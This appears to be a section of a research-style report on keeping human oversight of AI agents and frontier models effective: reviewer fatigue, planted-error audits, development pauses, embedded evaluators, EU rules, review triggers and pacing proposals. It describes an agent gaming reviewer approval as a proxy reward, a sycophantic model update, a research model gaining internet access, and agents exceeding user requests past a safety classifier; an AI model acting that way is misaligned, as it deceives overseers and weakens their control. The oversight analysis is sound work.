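Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired reviewers tend to approve plans that read well. If developers treat those approvals as evidence of success and train on them, the agent learns to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which weakens the next review. Approval would then be a proxy reward that the agent could raise without improving its work. The developer could see a stable approval rate and learn very little from it. The paper has no experiment showing this loop in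 a deployed agent.

Proposed remedies include enforced breaks, rotating people between assisted and unassisted work, and shifts that divide long tasks among several reviewers. Organisations can also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and have others audit past decisions. Mitchell and colleagues point out that these measures still work when a reviewer's judgement has declined, because they don't depend on the reviewer noticing the decline.

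But a ten-minute break each hour reduces the reviewer's capacity from 20 cases an hour to 16.7. If 18 cases arrive each hour, the queue grows without limit. A second reviewer with the same breaks would bring the average time down to about 5 minutes.

Planted errors also increase delays. If they make up 4% of all cases, arrivals rise from 18 to 18.75 an hour and the average time rises from 30 to 48 minutes. They give the organisation about 30 test cases in a 40-hour week. If the reviewer catches 24 of them, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. That is precise enough to notice a large decline within a week, but not a small one. Planted errors also make faults less rare, which may keep reviewers more alert.

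Tracking review times can also help detect slipping attention. People may be paying less attention if they spend less time on each case while approving the same share, or no more time on complicated cases than on simple ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tracking is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can stop being useful once people know their employer judges them by it.

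Mitchell and colleagues reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as they happen. Better explanations and logs would help, though less than some people expect, because a tired person still has to read them and a convincing explanation can increase misplaced trust. Much of the evidence comes from older kinds of automation or from people's accounts of their own experience, and nobody has yet tested the remedies together on agents.

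### Pauses and waiting periods

Companies also review whole models, which takes days or weeks. Their recent interventions followed different schedules.

| Intervention | Dates | Length | What prompted it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI withdraws a sycophantic GPT-4o update | 24–29 April 2025 | about 5 days from release to full rollback | complaints and staff review after release |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September–1 October 2026 | 11 days | a research model gained limited internet access |
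| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model | November 2026 to January 2027 | at least 6 weeks | a decision to raise security and alignment standards |
| Anthropic waits before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | after training each such model | 14 days | the end of training |

In both of its cases, OpenAI acted after something had gone wrong. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, said the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Their essay did not name an outside verifier.

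Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before any incident had occurred. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company wanted time to secure its model weights and improve alignment, and may extend the wait. The wait is an experiment and applies only to research aimed at making future models more capable.

A company learns more from a 14-day wait if it does more testing in that time. In the earlier change-detection example, an overseer who audited 100 tasks a day needed about 13 days on average to detect a rise in skipped tests from 2% to 4%, so a 14-day wait would often end before the overseer detected the rise. With 1,000 audits a day, the average delay would be less than two days.

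### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator who sees a model only shortly before release has little time to find problems and may have no access to earlier versions. Embedded evaluators work inside the company instead. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope.

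In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants the law to require such access at every frontier AI company. The access would let outsiders measure more quickly, without waiting for a release or a published report. But they influence the company mainly by reporting what they find, so a correction still takes as long as the company or a government takes to act.

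### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it sets no review interval. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Another article generally gives providers 15 days after learning of a serious incident to report it.

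These duties don't apply yet. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education and the administration of justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Many agents may fall outside both groups. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that regulators' intermittent monitoring is poorly suited to agents that keep acting and adapting between checks.

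EU data protection law restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. The World Economic Forum article notes that a token human review doesn't satisfy this rule. The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the decision and enough knowledge to judge it. Requiring that authority by law is easier than ensuring that the reviewer keeps the necessary skill.

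### Reviewing by the calendar or by measured change

A fixed review interval works well only if the amount of change between reviews stays roughly the same. Recent measurements of pretraining loss show that this condition can quickly stop holding. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures its errors on text it was not trained on. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, or 7.1 times faster.

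With reviews every six months, the loss would have fallen by 0.011 between reviews at the old pace and by 0.078 at the new one. To keep the change at 0.011, the company would have to review every 26 days.

A trigger set at 0.011 would make that adjustment automatically, but someone would still have to do the extra reviews. If each review takes three weeks, the team gets five days before the next one, and if each takes four, the team falls further behind every time. A trigger also needs timely data. OpenAI published these figures in November 2026, about nine months after the change began, so an outside overseer relying on publication would have reacted late.

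People disagree about the cause of the acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining and then applied the accumulated research all at once. In that case, the fast pace may not last. This matters to an overseer choosing next year's review dates, but a trigger can prompt a review whenever a change occurs.

The choice of measure matters more. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indexes of model capability showed no such break. METR's researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found no acceleration in capabilities on one of its four measures, a coding test with only five attempts and no outside tools.

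Loss also doesn't reflect what a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, a later OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A trigger based on loss would have prompted few reviews while reasoning models made major advances. It would also have missed the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which changed the model's behaviour without new pretraining.

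Measurement problems could also set off a trigger by mistake. Mowshowitz mentions possible effects from a change in how the models split text into pieces, and from the small amount of test data.

An overseer can combine fixed and triggered reviews, as *Keeping an Eye on AI* does for hospital systems. The triggers should cover several measures of both behaviour and capability, and the fixed reviews would catch changes the triggers missed.

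### Making development wait for oversight

Developers could slow the changes that people have to review, rather than have people review them faster. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. The signatories argue that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone.

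OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on loss and other measurements. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), companies would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. AI development beyond the limit would then have to wait for human oversight to reach that milestone, however long it took.

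Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that limiting pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief quotes him as saying this may be "a more dangerous path". Each company also measures loss on its own code, so the numbers aren't comparable.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add that a company could game the measure. A model that never produced the letter "Z" could be very capable and still have an infinite loss on ordinary text. Better training methods would also accumulate during the slowdown, so progress could jump if the limit were lifted. They still support the proposal, preferably with an outside adjudicator and limits on unused improvements, because even a temporary delay gives people more time to prepare.

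Larsen and his co-authors work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has also estimated how much time Anthropic's measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median estimates, which are highly uncertain:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
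| 14-day wait, applied throughout the period of rapid progress | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, applied from January 2027 to every model improvement | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland estimates that the single six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because research continues while the training run is on hold. The 14-day wait postpones them longer because it recurs with every new frontier model and delays each one's use in the research that produces the next.

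Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is describing how far the delay sets Anthropic back against its competitors, while Lifland is estimating how much it affects when dangerous AI arrives, so both can be right. Neither figure measures how much Anthropic's security or alignment will improve during the delay.

Critics who want a longer slowdown find these steps inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models follow once AI starts improving itself. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown.

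The main objection to slowing down is that others may continue. In an essay passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the US lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He considers a full halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland instead concludes from the same short lead that a long slowdown needs an international agreement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that the US has other ways to slow China.

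### Automating more of the review

Automated review can keep up with a growing number of agents far better than human review can. If agents take 1,000 actions an hour and each reviewer can check 20, checking every action would take at least 50 reviewers. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that blocks risky actions without asking the user. In tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, 1,000 actions an hour would produce about four false alarms, and one person could review each in under 4 minutes on average.

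The classifier also let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automatic checks only as a supplement to human review, for properties that don't require judgement.

Faster review also doesn't help if the reviewing model shares the agent's blind spots. Ten copies of the same model can all make the same mistake when checking an action. Human reviewers provide a partly independent check, but only if they can still do the work themselves. The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots practise flying without autopilot.

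Automation could free up time for that practice. A reviewer who gets four alarms an hour could spend half of each hour working unaided and still finish each alarm in about 10 minutes on average.
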